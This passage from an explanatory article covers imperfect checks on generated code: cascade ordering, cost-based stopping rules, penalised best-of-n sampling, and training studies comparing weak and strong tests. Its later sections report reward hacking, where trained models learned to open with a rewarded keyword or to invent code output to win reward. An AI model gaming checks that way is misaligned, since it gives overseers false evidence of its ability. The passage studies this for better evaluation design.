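2. Run the two audits, repeating the search with new seeds and submitting wrong candidates on purpose. If every top candidate has the same flaw, change the evaluator and search again.
3. Hold out some of the existing tests and randomize any settings that are accidents of the evaluator. Both mostly take computing time.
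4. Write new tests, or search for failures, where the audits found gaps. Run each new test on a reference solution first.
5. Choose varied finalists, then run slow simulations or exact checks on them.
6. Spend what remains of the search budget on physical trials.

The order follows the rule for cascades, which is to start with the checks that use the least of the budget per rejected candidate. It will sometimes change, because an exact check that takes less than a second belongs near the front, and a team with an idle robot may prefer to run a physical trial early rather than spend a month improving the simulator.

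### When to stop

The next check is worth buying if the losses it prevents are greater than its price plus the losses it causes. Let s be the current share of sound candidates, L the cost of using a flawed candidate, R the cost of rejecting a sound one and c the price of checking one candidate. If the designer plans to use every candidate that passes, the condition is

(1 − s)(1 − f)L > s × r × R + c.

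Here f and r are the check's rates of false passes and false rejections among candidates that have already passed the earlier checks, so overlap between checks affects the decision through these two rates.

Suppose we lose 100 units by using a flawed candidate, 10 by rejecting a sound one, and 5 for each check we run on a candidate. Every check is as strong as the first, and their errors are independent.

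| Check | Sound share before it | Loss prevented per candidate | Price plus loss caused | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 67% | 26.4 | 5.3 | Buy |
| Third | 91% | 7.5 | 5.5 | Buy |
| Fourth | 98% | 1.7 | 5.5 | Stop |

If the second check had the 60% false pass rate from the overlap example, it would prevent a loss of only 13.2, so it would still be worth buying at a price of 5 but not at 15. If its false pass rate were 100%, it would not be worth running even if it were free.

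The price should include a share of any fixed costs. A set of tests that costs 2,000 to write and 1 to run on each candidate comes to 5.7 per candidate for a class of 425.

How much harm a false rejection does depends on the search. A designer who needs one candidate and has hundreds to choose from loses almost nothing by rejecting a sound one. The designer can also run the second check on one candidate at a time and stop when one passes, which takes 1.4 runs on average in this example. A false rejection does more harm in an evolutionary search, which builds on the candidates it keeps.

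Real tests can have very high false rejection rates. *CodeContests+* (2025) used 1.72 million submissions to examine the tests for 10,166 programming-contest problems from an older collection. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct submissions. The tests in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) did much better, accepting 91.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 87.8% of wrong ones. Passing a check with those rates would multiply the odds of soundness by 7.5, compared with 4.75 for the first check in the invented example.

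To apply the rule, the designer also needs an estimate of s, which can come from examining a random sample of the remaining candidates as carefully as possible. In the example, stopping makes sense once fewer than about 7% are flawed. At 95% confidence, finding no flaws in 20 candidates shows only that at most 14% are flawed, and getting below 7% takes 43 candidates without a flaw. If those examinations use much of the budget, adding one more check may use less of it than proving that the check is unnecessary.

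### Drawing more candidates instead

Using the budget to draw more candidates until one passes can't raise the share of passing candidates that are sound, which stays at 67% with the first check alone. Adding a second, independent check would raise that share to 91%.

Stroebl and colleagues studied the ceiling in 2024, with models that are now old. Like Iyengar, they accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then judged them with a larger suite. For several weak models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so drawing more samples could not have closed the gap.

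They also asked how many draws are worthwhile if submitting a wrong program is penalized. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8, and the score was zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though drawing carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero draws.

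More draws can lower the score because tasks differ in difficulty. The model usually solves the easy ones within a few draws, so later draws go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

In an invented example, a correct program that passes earns 1 point, an incorrect one that passes loses 4, and the model attempts eight easy tasks and two hard ones. Every program for an easy task passes, and 95% of them are correct, so each easy task earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75 points. On a hard task, only one program in 20 passes, and 30% of those are correct, so each pass loses an average of 2.5 points. With one draw per task, the expected total is 5.75. With up to 50 draws per task, the model almost always finds a program that passes on the hard tasks, and the expected total falls to about 1.4.

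With a penalty of C, a passing program is worth submitting only if its chance of being correct is above C/(1 + C), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. Better tests can therefore make additional draws worthwhile, as long as the model sometimes produces a correct program. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) develops this into a general theory in which the result depends on the check's error rates and on how well the generator covers the good answers.

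Improving an evaluator that chooses among finished candidates can therefore improve the result directly. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that finer scores, repeated scoring and separate criteria led to better choices among several attempts by AI agents. The benefit is less certain when the evaluator is used to train the model that produces the candidates.

### Training with weak and strong tests

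Rajan's audit showed that coding tasks can reward wrong programs, but not how much this harms a model trained on them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this directly by training two copies of the same model on the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, with the same random seeds and settings. One copy earned a reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task from MBPP+, an extended version of the benchmark.

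In each of 400 training steps, the model wrote groups of eight programs per task, and training raised the probability of programs that scored above their group's average. Zhang repeated the experiment with five seeds and three model families: Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and what would count as a meaningful difference before seeing the results.

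The weak tests gave the Qwen model 8.4 percentage points more reward during training than the strong tests did. Zhang then used the strong tests to score both trained versions on 292 tasks absent from training. The version trained on strong tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. In all three families, the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points, the preregistered limit for a meaningful loss.

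The strong tests therefore corrected the measurement but barely changed what the model learned. The comparison should if anything have favoured the strong tests, since the final scores also came from them. But the training run raised the Qwen model's held-out scores by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit of Zhang's main estimate, would be about a third of that gain.

The training method helps to explain the small effect. Each program's training signal is

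(reward − group average)/group standard deviation.

Suppose three of the eight programs in a group are correct, one is wrong but passes the weak tests, and four fail. Under the weak tests, the four that pass each get a signal of +1 and the other four get −1. Under the strong tests, the three correct programs get +1.29 and the rest get −0.77. The weak tests reward the wrong program, but they still reward the correct ones too. Only groups in which every passing program is wrong push the model entirely towards wrong code, and these made up 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

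Zhang also found that the untrained models already made most of the mistakes that the weak tests later rewarded. The share of rewarded programs that failed the strong tests didn't grow during training, and the models showed no sign of having learned to cheat.

### Predicting where wrong code earns a reward

Before training, Zhang ran a quick audit in which the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task. Among the programs that passed a task's weak tests, Zhang recorded the share that failed its strong tests. This share predicted how often the task would reward programs that passed only the weak tests during training.

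| Model | Rank correlation between audit and training | Rewarded programs that failed the strong tests, flagged tasks minus others | Share of those failures that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 48% |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 63% |

With the Qwen model, 45.9% of rewarded programs on flagged tasks failed the strong tests, compared with 2.1% on unflagged tasks. Adjusting for task difficulty hardly changed the correlation.

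The last column shows why a designer shouldn't treat every such failure as a bug. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 failures for the Qwen model and judged just under half of the programs to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as an invalid test input, a time limit or a strong test that rejected correct code. Successive revisions of the review rules lowered the estimate from 69% to 60% and then to 48%, and the final 95% interval is 36% to 61%.

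The audit also missed 74 weak tasks on which training later revealed wrongly rewarded programs. On a typical one, 14 of the 16 sampled programs had passed the weak tests. The audit found no failures among those 14, but that still allows for a false pass rate of up to 19%.

A designer can use the audit to decide which tests to repair. In Zhang's data, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the rewarded programs that failed the strong tests. Repairing the tests for those 18 tasks would take much less work than rewriting every suite, although some of the repairs would be to the strong tests.

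### Larger models and longer training

Zhang's result may not hold for larger models. A model can exploit a gap in the checks only if it sometimes produces an answer that slips through it, and a stronger model may find gaps that a small one never does. The tasks were also very short, and the difference between scores on visible and hidden tests tends to grow as programs get longer.

Zhang trained two of the model families, DeepSeek and Llama, for longer (800 steps, with three seeds each) and again found no growth in wrongly rewarded code. The DeepSeek result is good evidence that the problem wasn't growing. The Llama test was weaker and would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. Both tests reused the same 250 tasks.

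The kind of gap probably matters more than the number of steps. In MBPP, each task's tests miss different mistakes, so a trick that works on one task usually doesn't work on another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created gaps that models could exploit on every task. They trained models to add and subtract decimals but also rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

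The false pass rate before training did not predict these outcomes, because a rare trick can become common once it earns a reward. Random errors in the reward mostly just slowed learning. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training can work despite random errors if the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The first check in the invented example would easily meet this condition, with a difference of 75 points (95% − 20%). But meeting it doesn't rule out a trick that the model learns to repeat. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studied random errors in rewards for code, notes that its controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

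Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and reached much the same conclusion. Learning stalls or collapses when a model can learn to trigger false passes, while random errors mostly delay learning. In one case they describe, a far more accurate answer checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The evidence has large gaps. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used one above 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of imperfect checks for AI agents on long tasks.

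Better tests helped more in two experiments with 32-billion-parameter models than in Zhang's study. In *CodeContests+*, a model trained with better tests solved 81.2% of medium-difficulty problems on a separate benchmark, compared with 78.6% for one trained with the original tests. The gains on easy and hard problems were about 1 percentage point. Many of the original tests rejected nearly all correct programs, so much of the improvement may have come from removing false rejections.

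The second experiment is closer to Zhang's. Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 contest problems with roughly 40 tests per problem. The model scored 67.8% on new problems when trained with their more varied tests, compared with 65.4% with the original tests. Choosing a more varied set from the existing tests gave 66.9%, so reducing overlap seems to have helped even without new tests. But training with three other improved test suites gave scores between 65.3% and 66.2%, and the researchers didn't report how much scores varied between seeds, so it's hard to tell how much of the 2.4-point gain would remain if the experiment were repeated.

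About 10% of the accepted tests were still invalid. Giving a small reward, rather than none, for passing some of the tests raised the score to 68.4%, perhaps because one faulty test no longer removed the whole reward.

A designer training a larger model can run the strong tests on a sample of rewarded programs throughout training. A rising share of failures would suggest the model is learning to exploit a gap. Using the strong tests for only some of the rewards may not be enough once a trick is available. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues found that with a perfect check every ten steps, training was delayed rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required a check every two steps.
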